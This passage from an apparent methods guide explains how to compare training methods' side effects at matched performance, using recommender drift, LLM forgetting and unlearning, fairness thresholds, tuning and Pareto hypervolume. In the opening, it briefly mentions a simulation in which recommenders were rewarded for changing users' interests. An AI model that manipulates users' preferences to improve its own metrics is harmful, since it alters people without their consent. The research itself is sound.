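A plot of drift against accuracy can look the same whichever of the three explanations is true, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart. They can make a recommender less accurate and see whether drift slows, or keep its users from changing and see whether accuracy falls. Farquhar and colleagues came close to the second experiment when they removed the reward for changing users' interests. Accuracy barely changed, so the extra drift had probably contributed little to it in that simulation.

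### Objections to matching

Companies generally run each method as well as they can and wouldn't choose 60% accuracy when 70% costs the same, so a matched comparison may describe a choice that no operator faces. This is a good objection if the aim is to predict the result of switching methods, because the total effect is then the right quantity. But normal settings change. If the operators of recommender B improve it to 70% accuracy next year, its drift will exceed A's, and the raw comparison that favored B will be out of date.

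Pearl makes a similar argument about a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise become pregnant. That number varies with marital status and between cultures. The pill's direct biological effect does not depend on pregnancy rates, so it is more useful for other populations. The direct effect of a training method is probably less stable, since it can vary with the task and the users, but it does not depend on how hard operators currently push each method.

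Another objection is that the matched level may be one nobody would use. If every recommender on the market has an accuracy between 65% and 75%, a comparison at 50% is of little interest, and the ranking there may not hold at 70%. Pearl advises choosing a fixed level that represents the policy under consideration. Sometimes no suitable level exists. If one method always scores below 60% and the other always above 70%, any figure for the difference at 65% is an extrapolation, and researchers should label it as such.

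The hardest objection to answer is that a handicapped model may be unnatural. To bring a 70% recommender down to 60%, engineers might stop its training early, shrink its network or make it pick some articles at random. Random picks also show users a wider range of topics, which may itself reduce drift. Each way of lowering accuracy may therefore give a different drift at 60%, in which case "the drift of method A at 60% accuracy" has no single value.

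Montgomery and colleagues describe the same difficulty in experiments on people. Researchers can try to manipulate a mediator directly, but it is very hard to find something that changes the mediator without affecting the outcome in any other way. For training methods, the best partial answer is to lower performance in more than one way and check that the ranking stays the same. If the ranking changes, the result applies only to the particular handicapped model. That result can still be useful when the handicap is realistic, such as when a company would stop training early to save money.

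### Which decision needs which comparison

The regulator concerned with apps already in use needs the total effect, while the engineer who must deliver 70% accuracy needs the direct effect at that level. A company that will switch methods and accept whatever accuracy results also needs the total effect, but it should also consider the change in accuracy, which may benefit users. A researcher who claims that one method makes recommenders more prone to change users, for reasons other than higher accuracy, needs direct effects at several accuracy levels, with accuracy measured on unchanged users.

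Two decisions about the same treatment can require different measures of its effect. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients who get them take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. Someone deciding whether to approve the drug needs to know its total effect, given how people now use aspirin. Someone deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin.

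Some decisions call for an average of direct effects. Imagine a publisher that uses method B for all its regional news apps and plans to replace it with method A, while holding each app at its present accuracy. Pearl calls the relevant quantity the natural direct effect, because it keeps performance at the level each case would have had without the switch. In simple cases it is

$$NDE=\sum_p CDE(p)\,\Pr(P=p\mid do(M=B)),$$

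which weights the direct effect at each level by how often method B reaches that level. If half of the apps are at 60% accuracy and half at 70%, the switch will change average drift by half of −0.06 plus half of −0.08, or −0.07.

The formula assumes that nothing affects both an app's accuracy and how easily its readers change. This assumption might fail for apps with many young readers, if young readers were both easier to predict and quicker to take up new interests. The publisher could then estimate the direct effects separately for apps with young and older readers, and average the results, weighted by how many apps of each kind it runs.

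## How can two methods be brought to the same performance?

Two training methods rarely finish with the same score, and the one with the lower score may have a smaller side effect because it learned less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small language model, BERT, on several text-classification tasks in turn and measured how much accuracy it lost on earlier tasks. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, lost 19.9 percentage points on average. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, lost 0.6 points. But full fine-tuning ended with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%, so it must have learned the tasks considerably better at first. LoRA may therefore have forgotten less partly because it had learned less.

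Researchers can bring two methods to the same performance by picking suitable checkpoints, varying the settings, making the target performance part of the training, or adjusting the finished models. They can then measure how much of the difference in side effects remains.

### Reading off checkpoints

The procedure that takes the least extra work uses checkpoints, the copies of the model that engineers already save during training. Researchers score every checkpoint, take each method's first checkpoint to reach the target, and compare the side effects of those checkpoints. They also need to say how close a match has to be. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares two optimizers (the algorithms that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights) at points where their training losses agree to within 1/50.

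Comparing the first checkpoints to reach the same performance works poorly for side effects that build up over time. In the invented example used earlier to explain the crossover in the recommender simulation, both methods changed users by 1 unit per step, but one took 300 steps to reach 60% accuracy and the other took 800. Their first checkpoints at 60% would therefore show 300 and 800 units of drift. If the methods are trained on real users, the slower one does change them more. If engineers train the recommender in a simulator and release it afterwards, it is fairer to freeze both checkpoints and run each on fresh users for the same number of steps.

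Another problem is that engineers usually shrink the learning rate, which is the size of each learning step, towards zero over a run. Performance can improve a lot near the end, and a checkpoint from the middle of the run misses that improvement. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so the optimizer that is ahead halfway through may not be ahead at the end.

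*ZEMA* (2026), which introduces another optimizer, acknowledges that its intermediate scores are not comparable with those of finished runs, but argues that two methods on the same schedule can still be compared at each checkpoint. This is reasonable when both checkpoints come from the same step. But matching on performance usually pairs checkpoints from different steps, such as step 3,000 of one run and step 8,000 of another, so their learning rates will differ even if the runs share a schedule.

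Some evidence suggests that the problem is often mild. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared different lengths of warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. After warmup, it branched off copies of the runs and lowered each copy's learning rate to the end of the schedule. The ranking of the warmup lengths mostly stayed the same. This is weak support for checkpoint matching in general, because the experiment used one model of 100 million parameters and one random seed, and ranked settings by loss, not by side effects. Branching is still a useful remedy, because researchers can finish the schedule from each candidate checkpoint and then measure both performance and side effects. Since performance will rise during the last stretch, they have to branch off somewhat below the target and may need a few attempts to reach it.

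### Sweeping the settings

A sweep varies something that raises or lowers performance, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps or the weight of a penalty. Researchers train each method several times at each setting, average the performance and side effects of those runs, and interpolate between the averages. Suppose one method averages 65% accuracy and a drift of 0.24 at one setting, and 75% accuracy and a drift of 0.36 at the next. Its estimated drift at 70% accuracy is halfway between, or 0.30.

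A sweep averages all the runs at each setting, so it avoids the false differences that come from selecting runs that happened to score 70%. But it assumes that the curve is fairly straight between neighboring settings. If drift stays at 0.24 up to 72% accuracy and then climbs steeply, the estimate of 0.30 is too high by 0.06. Training more runs at a setting close to the target fixes this error.

Sweeps are common in research on *unlearning*, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or information that would help someone build a weapon. Performance here is how thoroughly the method removes the targeted knowledge. The main side effect is that the model tends to forget other things too. Researchers can sweep the learning rate, for example. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), raising it generally removed more of the targeted knowledge but destroyed the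 model's usefulness.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested every unlearning method at a range of strengths, on three model architectures, because a comparison at one strength can hide how fast a model's other abilities decline as unlearning gets stronger. The paper's proposed method kept clearly more of those abilities only towards the stronger end of the range, so a comparison at a mild setting would have found little difference.

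The main drawback of interpolation is that it requires many training runs. Comparing two methods at five settings each, with the ten seeds per setting that Krishnamachari recommends, takes 100 runs. The problem with handicapped models described in the previous section also applies to interpolation, so researchers may need to sweep a second setting.

### Writing the target into the training

Engineers can make the performance level a condition of training. To compare drift at 70% accuracy, they could train each recommender to solve

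$$\min_\theta S(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta)\ge 0.70,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $S$ for its drift and $P$ for its accuracy. One way to do this is to put a weight on accuracy in the training objective, raise the weight whenever accuracy falls below 70%, and lower it again when accuracy is comfortably above.

Both recommenders are now trained to reduce drift, so the comparison measures the least drift that each method can reach at 70% accuracy. That figure is useful to an engineer who plans to control drift, but it doesn't measure how much drift either method causes when nobody is controlling it.

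Other constraints work on each learning step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, correct the steps of an unlearning method so that they do not harm the rest of the model's knowledge. Let $g_u$ be the gradient for unlearning, so that training moves the weights in the direction $-g_u$, and let $g_r$ be the gradient of the model's error on material it should retain. If the inner product $\langle g_u,g_r\rangle$ is negative, the step will increase that error. The method then replaces $g_u$ with

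$$\tilde g_u=g_u+\frac{\max(-\langle g_u,g_r\rangle,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,$$

which is the closest gradient that does no such harm. For example, if $g_u=(3,-2)$ and $g_r=(0,1)$, the inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is $(3,0)$. The harmful part of the step disappears and the rest is unchanged.

The protection is only approximate, because it assumes that error changes linearly over one step, and because the researchers estimate $g_r$ from small samples of data, smoothing the estimates with a moving average. The constraint also limits the direction of each step without setting how much knowledge the model retains when training ends. Two unlearning methods with the same correction may therefore retain different amounts, so researchers would have to match them by some other means.

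Some studies set a permitted loss instead. *CALIBURN* (2026) counts an unlearning method as satisfactory if it achieves more than 80% of the unlearning of an established method, RMU, with no more than a 15% drop in general ability. This margin is easy to apply and explain, but models that pass can differ a good deal. The paper's base model scores 58.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. If the 15% is relative, an unlearned model could score anywhere from 49.4% to 58.1% and pass. A method that scores near the top of that range could probably have removed more knowledge and still passed. To compare two methods fairly, researchers would need to push both to the limit of the permitted loss.

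### Mixing the old and new weights

Adjusting a finished model avoids retraining it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) could not rank unlearning methods on their raw scores, so they developed an adjustment called *unlearning with control* in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*.

Their tests use questions and answers about invented authors. A language model first learns about all the authors, then unlearns 1%, 5% or 10% of the material. The researchers measure what remains by *extraction strength*, roughly the share of an answer that the model can complete on its own. A model that needs the first three words of a ten-word answer to reproduce the rest exactly scores 0.7. A good method gives a low score on the answers it was meant to remove and a high score on the others.

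*Gradient ascent* is ordinary training in reverse. Each step makes the targeted answers less likely, and nothing protects the model's other knowledge. *Negative preference optimization* also makes those answers less likely but multiplies the push on each one by

$$w=\frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta+p_0^\beta},$$

where $p$ is the answer's current probability, $p_0$ its probability before unlearning and $\beta$ a setting. This factor starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the answer becomes unlikely, so the push fades. The version in these tests also penalizes changes in the model's responses to other questions.

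Before unlearning 5% of the material, the model Llama-2-7B scored 0.77 on the targeted answers and 0.83 on the others. Gradient ascent reduced both scores to zero, while negative preference optimization reduced them to 0.09 and 0.50. Which method is better depends on how much weight one gives to removing the targeted answers and how much to keeping the others. Removal alone is a poor criterion, because a model that can no longer answer anything would get the best score.

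Unlearning with control brings the methods to a similar level of retained knowledge in four steps:

1. Mix the weights from before and after unlearning, using $(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\theta_{\text{new}}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If a weight was 2.0 before and 3.0 after, an $\alpha$ of 0.4 gives 2.4.
2. Measure the mixed model's score on the answers it should retain.
3. Find the largest $\alpha$ at which this score stays above a set share, $\tau$, of the original score.
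4. Compare the methods by their mixed models' scores on the targeted answers.

For Llama-2-7B the researchers set $\tau$ at 0.90, which puts the floor at about 0.745. They search for $\alpha$ by repeatedly halving the range, trying 0.5 first, then 0.75 if the model has retained enough or 0.25 if it has not, and so on. The table gives the results for the 5% task.

| Unlearning method | Score on retained answers | Score on targeted answers |
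|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on other answers | 0.743 | 0.339 |
| Gradient ascent plus a KL penalty on other answers | 0.721 | 0.095 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 0.772 | 0.550 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| RMU, which disrupts internal representations | 0.711 | 0.403 |

Negative preference optimization now looks far better than gradient ascent. When most of the other knowledge must be preserved, gradient ascent removes very little of the targeted knowledge, lowering the targeted score only from 0.77 to 0.70.

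This procedure compares performance at equal side effects, the reverse of comparing drift at equal accuracy. Both comparisons will give the same ranking if more removal always means more damage and the methods' trade-off curves do not cross.

The match is only approximate. The retained scores range from 0.71 to 0.78, and four of the six are below the floor that the procedure was supposed to guarantee. The search, as printed in the appendix, would explain this, because it returns the last $\alpha$ it tried even if that value failed the test. Returning the largest value that passed would keep every model above the floor.

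How much the mismatch matters depends on the pair of methods. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty and negative preference optimization are matched, since both retained 0.721, and they removed almost the same amount. Plain gradient ascent retained 0.057 more than negative preference optimization, and mixing in a larger share of its unlearned weights would have removed more. The mismatch probably does not explain its poor result, because on paraphrased questions it both retained less (0.40 compared with 0.48) and removed less (a targeted score of 0.48 compared with 0.28).

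However, the ranking may depend on $\tau$. Wang and colleagues write that it stays the same for different values, but their own figures for these two methods do not support this. Gradient ascent has a lower targeted score than negative preference optimization when $\tau$ is 0.6 (0.16 compared with 0.28), but a much higher one when $\tau$ is 0.9. Perhaps gradient ascent is better for someone who will accept heavy damage. But the mixed models at 0.6 were also badly matched, with retained scores of 0.47 for gradient ascent and 0.64 for negative preference optimization, and that alone might have produced the reversal.

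The researchers also considered tuning each method's hyperparameters until its retained score reached the target. They rejected this because the models were so sensitive to the settings that even intensive tuning often missed the target, and each attempt required running unlearning again. Mixing controlled the score more smoothly in their tests on two models and four methods, where retained scores mostly fell as $\alpha$ rose. The halving search relies on that pattern, because it could miss the largest acceptable $\alpha$ if the score fell, recovered and fell again.

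*UnlearningSoup* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for why intermediate mixes work. It treats the model's error on the final evaluation as a bowl-shaped function of its weights. If unlearning has overshot, the error falls and then rises along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, so a mix can have lower error than the model at either end. This explanation depends on the error being roughly bowl-shaped between the two models.

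A limitation of mixing is that it tests each method in combination with mixing, which may suit some methods better than others. But the combination takes few resources, and Wang and colleagues suggest using it in practice as well as in tests, so an operator who follows their advice will be running the mixed model anyway.

### Unprocessing in fairness research

Researchers studying fair classifiers faced a similar problem. A model that predicts who will repay a loan may make more mistakes about one group of applicants than another. *Error rate parity* requires the groups to have equal true positive rates (the share of good borrowers the model accepts) and equal false positive rates (the share of bad borrowers it accepts). Here the side effect is the gap in these rates between groups, and the performance is the model's accuracy.

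*Postprocessing*, a simple method published in 2016, leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group. A lender might accept applicants from one group if their estimated chance of repaying is at least 60%, and applicants from another group if it is at least 55%. Hundreds of later papers reported improving on postprocessing by changing the training data or the training itself. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that two errors distorted these comparisons.

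One error was to compare methods at different levels of parity. Researchers usually applied postprocessing until error rates were exactly equal, while the newer methods left a gap. Closing that remaining gap lowers accuracy, so postprocessing looked worse than it was. The other error was to compare methods built on different underlying models. A new method might have done well because its model was more accurate, not because it was better at achieving parity.

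To correct the first error, Cruz and Hardt made a version of postprocessing that permits a gap of size $r$. For every pair of groups $a$ and $b$ it requires

$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Big(\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid S=a,Y=y]-\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid S=b,Y=y]\Big)\le r,$$

where $S$ is the applicant's group, $Y$ is 1 if the applicant would repay and $\hat Y$ is 1 if the model accepts the application. Finding the most accurate thresholds under this condition is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

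To correct the second error, they invented *unprocessing*, which takes a model trained for parity and resets each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, ignoring parity. This recovers the unconstrained model implicit in the fair one.

Suppose an ordinary model has 82% accuracy and a gap of 0.30, while a model trained for parity has 79% accuracy and a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy to only 81%, the ordinary model has the better underlying predictions, and we'd expect it to be at least as accurate as the second model once postprocessing has reduced the ordinary model's gap to 0.05.

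On each dataset, Cruz and Hardt tested this expectation as follows:

1. They trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 algorithms, with hyperparameters chosen at random. Some algorithms included a fairness method and some did not.
2. They unprocessed all 1,000 and picked the most accurate, using validation data that played no part in training.
3. They postprocessed this one model to every permitted gap, in steps of 0.01, from zero up to the gap it had without any constraint.
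4. They compared the results with the 1,000 original models on separate test data.

They did this in 11 scenarios, using US census and medical survey data and 11,000 models in total. In every scenario, the single postprocessed model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within statistical error.

In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model came from an algorithm that included a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt take this to mean that the fairness method helped by producing more accurate predictions in the first place. Extra computing may be part of the reason, since some of these methods took at least ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. A comparison that ignored these differences in accuracy and training time would have credited the fairness method with a better trade-off between accuracy and parity.

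In theory, postprocessing is nearly guaranteed to be the best method only when the underlying predictions are close to the best possible, and researchers have constructed cases where it is not the best. The experiments cover only data in tables, where standard algorithms may come close to the best possible predictions. Results could differ for images and text. The medical survey was also much smaller than the census datasets, so its results were more uncertain.

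Group thresholds are an unusually good control because moving them does not change the model's scores. They also gave more precise results than training under a constraint, which produced models that varied widely in how well they met it.

Adjusting thresholds or mixing weights cannot undo a side effect that has already happened outside the model. If engineers mix the weights of a recommender with 75% accuracy until it scores 70%, the drift it has already caused in its users will remain. To measure how much drift the adjusted recommender causes, the engineers have to run it from the start on new users.

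### How equal is equal enough?

How closely two methods should match in performance depends on how steeply the side effect rises with performance. Suppose drift rises by 0.012 for each percentage point of accuracy. A mismatch of one point then creates a false difference of 0.012. To keep this error below a tenth of a true difference of about 0.06, researchers need to match the methods to within half a point.

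When researchers cannot bring two methods to nearly the same performance, they can correct for the remaining difference. *Statistical matching for conservation science*, which concerns studies of protected land and similar measures, points out that matching usually reduces differences between groups without eliminating them, and that researchers often follow it with a regression. For training methods, the correction should use the slope of side effects against performance across runs with different settings. The slope across runs with the same settings is less suitable, because chance may affect performance and side effects separately.

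Researchers should also choose the performance level before they see the results. Rankings can change with the level, as they did in the recommender simulation and between a $\tau$ of 0.6 and 0.9 in the unlearning tests, so someone who chooses the level afterwards could choose one that favors their preferred method. If nobody has a particular level in mind for using the system, it is better to compare the whole trade-off curves.

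Comparing two methods at the same score is still unfair if one is tuned worse than the other. A method with a badly chosen learning rate may need three times as many steps to reach 70% accuracy as it would with a good one, and cause more drift on the way. Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (2026) compares optimizers on a family of mathematical problems. The best learning rates for different optimizers typically differed by a factor of between 30 and more than 1,000, and tuning each optimizer separately changed the ranking in nearly all of 19 settings. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared the original LoRA with nine later variants and found that all ten came within 1–2% of each other once each had a suitable learning rate. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers reported to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as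 the standard one were at most 1.1 times as fast on the largest models tested when the standard one was also well tuned.

Good practice is still rare. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on methods that, like LoRA, adapt a model by training relatively few parameters. Only seven clearly documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three candidates, using separate validation data. Only nine documented repeating training runs for both the new method and its main competing method.

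When methods have similar limits, careful tuning can bring them to nearly the same performance without further matching. Li and colleagues tuned six methods separately and trained each with three seeds. When they adapted Qwen2.5-7B to write code, LoRA scored 52.2% and 64.3% on two coding tests, and a variant called PiSSA scored 52.4% and 63.9%. But PiSSA increased the model's error on general text 2.7 times as much as LoRA did. On Llama-3.1-8B, PiSSA increased that error four times as much, but the two methods were less well matched because PiSSA scored 3.5 points higher on one coding test and 0.9 points lower on the other.

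Li and colleagues tuned for performance on the task. Tuning for low side effects as well can change the result. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting when engineers tune for both.

### Regression to the mean

Two runs with the same measured score may not be equally good, because measured scores are noisy. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run will often score 68% or 72% on a test of 400 questions, where the standard error is 2.3 points. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about half a point.

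Suppose two methods average 75% and 65% accuracy, and half the variance between the measured scores of runs of the same method is noise. A researcher selects the runs of each method that measured 70%. For the stronger method this is an unusually low score, and part of the reason is probably bad luck in the test. For the weaker method it is an unusually high one, and part of the reason is probably good luck. If the true scores and the noise both follow normal distributions, the expected true score of a run that measured $x$ is

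$$\mu+\rho(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the method's average and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that is real, here 0.5. The stronger method's selected runs truly average 72.5%, and the weaker method's 67.5%.

The runs that look equal are therefore five points apart in true accuracy. At 1.2 units of drift per unit of accuracy, the stronger method will show 0.06 more drift, even if both methods cause the same drift at the same true accuracy. This difference is as large as method A's entire real advantage at 60% accuracy in the first table of invented recommenders.

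This bias works against the method with the better average score, whereas the bias from selecting lucky runs can favor it. The two biases could partly cancel, but not reliably, because one depends on errors in the test and the other on real differences between runs.

Researchers in health and social policy face the same problem when they match groups on earlier outcomes. According to *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, this matching reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others through regression to the mean. *A Quasi-Experimental Study of the Effects of Pre-Kindergarten Education on Pediatric Asthma* notes that the bias should grow when the groups start further apart and when repeated measurements of the same outcome are weakly correlated. The formula above implies the same, because the hidden gap in true scores is $(1-\rho)$ times the difference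 between the two averages. If only a tenth of the variance were noise, the gap would be one point instead of five, and the false difference in drift would be 0.012.

Checkpoint matching is especially vulnerable to noise in the scores. If researchers score 20 checkpoints from a run and take the first to reach 70%, they are likely to pick one that scored above its true performance by chance.

The simplest safeguard is to test the selected models again on new questions. In the example, the second scores would average 72.5% and 67.5%, showing that the two groups don't perform equally. Researchers who know the slope can then correct both groups to 70% by subtracting 0.03 from the stronger method's drift and adding 0.03 to the weaker method's, which removes the false gap. A sweep largely avoids the problem because it averages all the runs at each setting, so the errors in their scores tend to cancel.

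## How are methods compared across a whole range of performance?

Researchers can compare two methods' trade-off curves at every level of performance that both can reach. If the methods have no level in common, they can estimate how large a side effect is normal at each method's level of performance, then compare how far each method's side effect exceeds that estimate.

### Building a frontier

The standard rule for finding the Pareto frontier among many runs is *dominance*. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) defines one result as dominating another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A method's frontier consists of the results that no other result dominates.

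Suppose a researcher trains five recommenders by the same method, each with different settings.

| Accuracy | Drift | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.35 | Yes |
| 70% | 0.30 | Yes |
| 68% | 0.33 | No, the 70% run is more accurate and has less drift |
| 65% | 0.22 | Yes |
| 60% | 0.24 | No, the 65% run is more accurate and has less drift |

The researcher sorts the runs from most to least accurate, then keeps each run with lower drift than every run above it.

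Strictly, the frontier is a staircase, so an operator who needs at least 67% accuracy has to use the 70% recommender and accept a drift of 0.30. Sloping lines between the points make sense if the operator can split users between two recommenders. Giving half the users the 70% recommender and half the 65% one results in an average accuracy of 67.5% and an average drift of 0.26, as long as the two groups don't influence each other.

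### When the curves cross

In the earlier example of two news recommenders, method A's frontier dominates method B's, so an operator who cares only about accuracy and drift should choose A at either level.

Another method, C, might have a drift of 0.12 at 60% accuracy and 0.42 at 70%, compared with 0.18 and 0.30 for method A. Neither frontier dominates the other, because C causes less drift at 60% and A causes less at 70%. If both curves are straight, they cross at about 63% accuracy, so C causes less drift below that point and A causes less above it.

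The crossing point is an estimate. The gap between A and C changes by 0.018 for each point of accuracy, so an error of 0.02 in the gap moves the crossing by about one point. If the curves were nearly parallel, the same error could move it by ten points, and researchers would have little reason to report a crossing.

### Hypervolume

Researchers often want a single number for a whole frontier, and the most popular one is the *hypervolume*. With two measures it is an area, covering everything that the frontier dominates up to a chosen *reference point*. For a set $F$ of results with accuracy $a$ and drift $d$, and a reference point $(a_0,d_0)$ that is worse on both measures,

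$$HV(F)=\text{area}\Big(\bigcup_{(a,d)\in F}[a_0,a]\times[d,d_0]\Big).$$

A larger hypervolume is better. According to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), the measure began as a way to assess algorithms that optimize several goals at once.

Take a reference point with an accuracy of 0.5 and a drift of 0.5. Between 50% and 60% accuracy, the lowest drift that method A offers is 0.18, which gives a strip 0.1 wide and 0.32 high. Between 60% and 70% the lowest drift is 0.30, which gives a strip 0.1 wide and 0.20 high. The same calculation works for B:

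$$HV(A)=0.1\times0.32+0.1\times0.20=0.052,$$
$$HV(B)=0.1\times0.26+0.1\times0.12=0.038.$$

The difference in hypervolume is 0.014. Dividing it by the accuracy range of 0.2 gives 0.07, the average of A's advantages at 60% accuracy (0.06) and 70% (0.08). So when two methods reach the same top accuracy, the difference in hypervolume adds up comparisons at matched accuracy, with equal weight for every accuracy level above the reference point.

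*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) calls hypervolume "strictly Pareto compliant", meaning that if one frontier dominates another, the dominating frontier has the larger hypervolume. But a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance, and when frontiers cross, the methods' ranking can depend on the choice of reference point.

| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of C |
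|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy, drift of 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| 10% accuracy, drift of 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.198 |

Both reference points are defensible. A recommender that picks at random among ten equally popular types of article would be right 10% of the time, so 10% is a natural floor. But nobody trained a recommender with 20% or 30% accuracy, so the calculation uses the 60% recommenders for those levels. This makes C's advantage at 60% count five times as much as before.

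*Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example of the same reversal, in which one set of solutions beats another 44 to 40 with a reference point of (11, 9) but loses 48 to 49 with (10, 11). *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) follows a common convention, which places the reference point beyond the worst values on the combined frontier by a tenth of the range. For A and C, this puts the reference point at an accuracy of 59% and a drift of 0.318. A then scores 0.0032 to C's 0.0020, and C's 70% recommender adds nothing to C's total because its drift exceeds 0.318.

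*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) recommends a distant reference point if the person choosing prefers extreme solutions. For side effects, it is probably better to set the reference point at the limits of what is acceptable, such as the lowest accuracy worth releasing and the highest tolerable drift. A recommender outside those limits then rightly gets no credit.

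The scale of measurement can also change the ranking. With the first reference point, A ranks above C, but the order reverses if the researcher measures the logarithm of drift. The logarithm reflects proportional differences, and A has 50% more drift than C at 60% accuracy, while C has 40% more than A at 70%. Researchers who report hypervolume should therefore show the curves as well.

### The method with more runs looks better

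A frontier keeps only the best results, so a method with more runs is more likely to benefit from a lucky one. Suppose two equivalent methods both produce recommenders with 70% accuracy and an average drift of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. The best of 10 runs will have a drift of about 0.27, and the best of 100 runs about 0.25. A researcher who ran one method 10 times and the other 100 times would see a gap of about 0.02 caused entirely by the difference in the number of runs.

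If this variation is measurement error, the winning recommender's drift will regress to the mean of about 0.30 on new users. If the variation is real, the recommender does cause less drift, and a company could sensibly release it. But the other method would probably have produced one just as good in 100 attempts.

The simplest precaution is to give both methods the same number of settings and seeds. Averaging results across seeds at each setting, as in a sweep, also helps. The best of many averages will still be partly due to luck, so researchers should choose the frontier on one set of data and measure it on another.

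Feurer and colleagues trained two standard kinds of classifier, random forests and linear models, on German credit records. They tried up to 500 random settings for each kind and scored each classifier on precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). They chose the frontier on validation data, then scored the chosen models on test data.

Some of the chosen models dominated others on the test data, so the frontier no longer had a single hypervolume. Feurer and colleagues therefore calculated two. The optimistic one uses only the chosen models that no other chosen model dominates. The pessimistic one uses only those that dominate no other chosen model, which represents a user who picks badly.

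| Settings tried | Random forest, validation | Random forest, test (pessimistic to optimistic) | Linear model, validation | Linear model, test (pessimistic to optimistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 to 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597 to 0.599 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 to 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.563 to 0.580 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 to 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586 to 0.599 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 to 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564 to 0.592 |

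Increasing the number of settings always raised the validation figure but not always the test figures. For the linear model, both test figures dropped when the number of settings increased from 200 to 500.

One method clearly has the larger hypervolume if its pessimistic figure exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this rule, the linear model wins after 50 settings, the random forest wins after 100 and 200, and neither wins after 500. Feurer and colleagues call the result at 100 undecided, although the figures in their table satisfy the rule. Even at 200 settings, the random forest's frontier did not dominate the linear model's. The experiment used one split of the data and one model per setting, so we can't tell whether these changes came from trying more settings or from chance.

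Researchers can use a *bootstrap* to put an interval around the gap between two curves. If they have ten seeds at each setting, they draw ten at random with replacement, so some seeds appear more than once and others not at all. They average the results from the drawn seeds, redraw both curves and record the gap at each accuracy level. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps recorded at each level gives a rough interval. The same procedure gives an interval for the hypervolume or the crossing point.

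An *attainment surface* shows how much whole frontiers vary. Researchers repeat the entire sweep of settings $n$ times with different seeds, which gives $n$ frontiers. The attainment function is then

$$\alpha(a,d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{sweep } i \text{ has a result with accuracy}\ge a \text{ and drift}\le d\big].$$

If seven of ten sweeps include a recommender with at least 70% accuracy and at most 0.30 drift, $\alpha(0.70,0.30)$ is 0.7. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) compares the line where $\alpha$ is 0.5 to a median, and the lines at 0.25 and 0.75 to quartiles. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language-model designs, uses these surfaces because overlaying several frontiers does not show clearly how they vary.

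A significance test can also compare two methods' attainment functions. *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) describes one that resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two distributions. None of this needs more computing than the sweeps already described, because ten seeds at each of five settings can be treated as ten sweeps of five settings.

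### When the performance ranges do not overlap

If one method never reaches the other's performance, researchers cannot use a frontier to compare their side effects at equal performance. They can instead use many other models to find out how the side effect normally changes with performance.

Suppose ordinary recommenders have a drift of 0.20 at 60% accuracy, and drift rises by 0.012 with each percentage point of accuracy. Method E reaches at most 57% accuracy, where its drift is 0.15. Method F never scores below 74%, where its drift is 0.41. The trend predicts a drift of 0.164 for E and 0.368 for F, so E drifts 0.014 less than predicted and F drifts 0.042 more. The trend accounts for 0.204 of the raw difference of 0.26 and leaves 0.056 unexplained.

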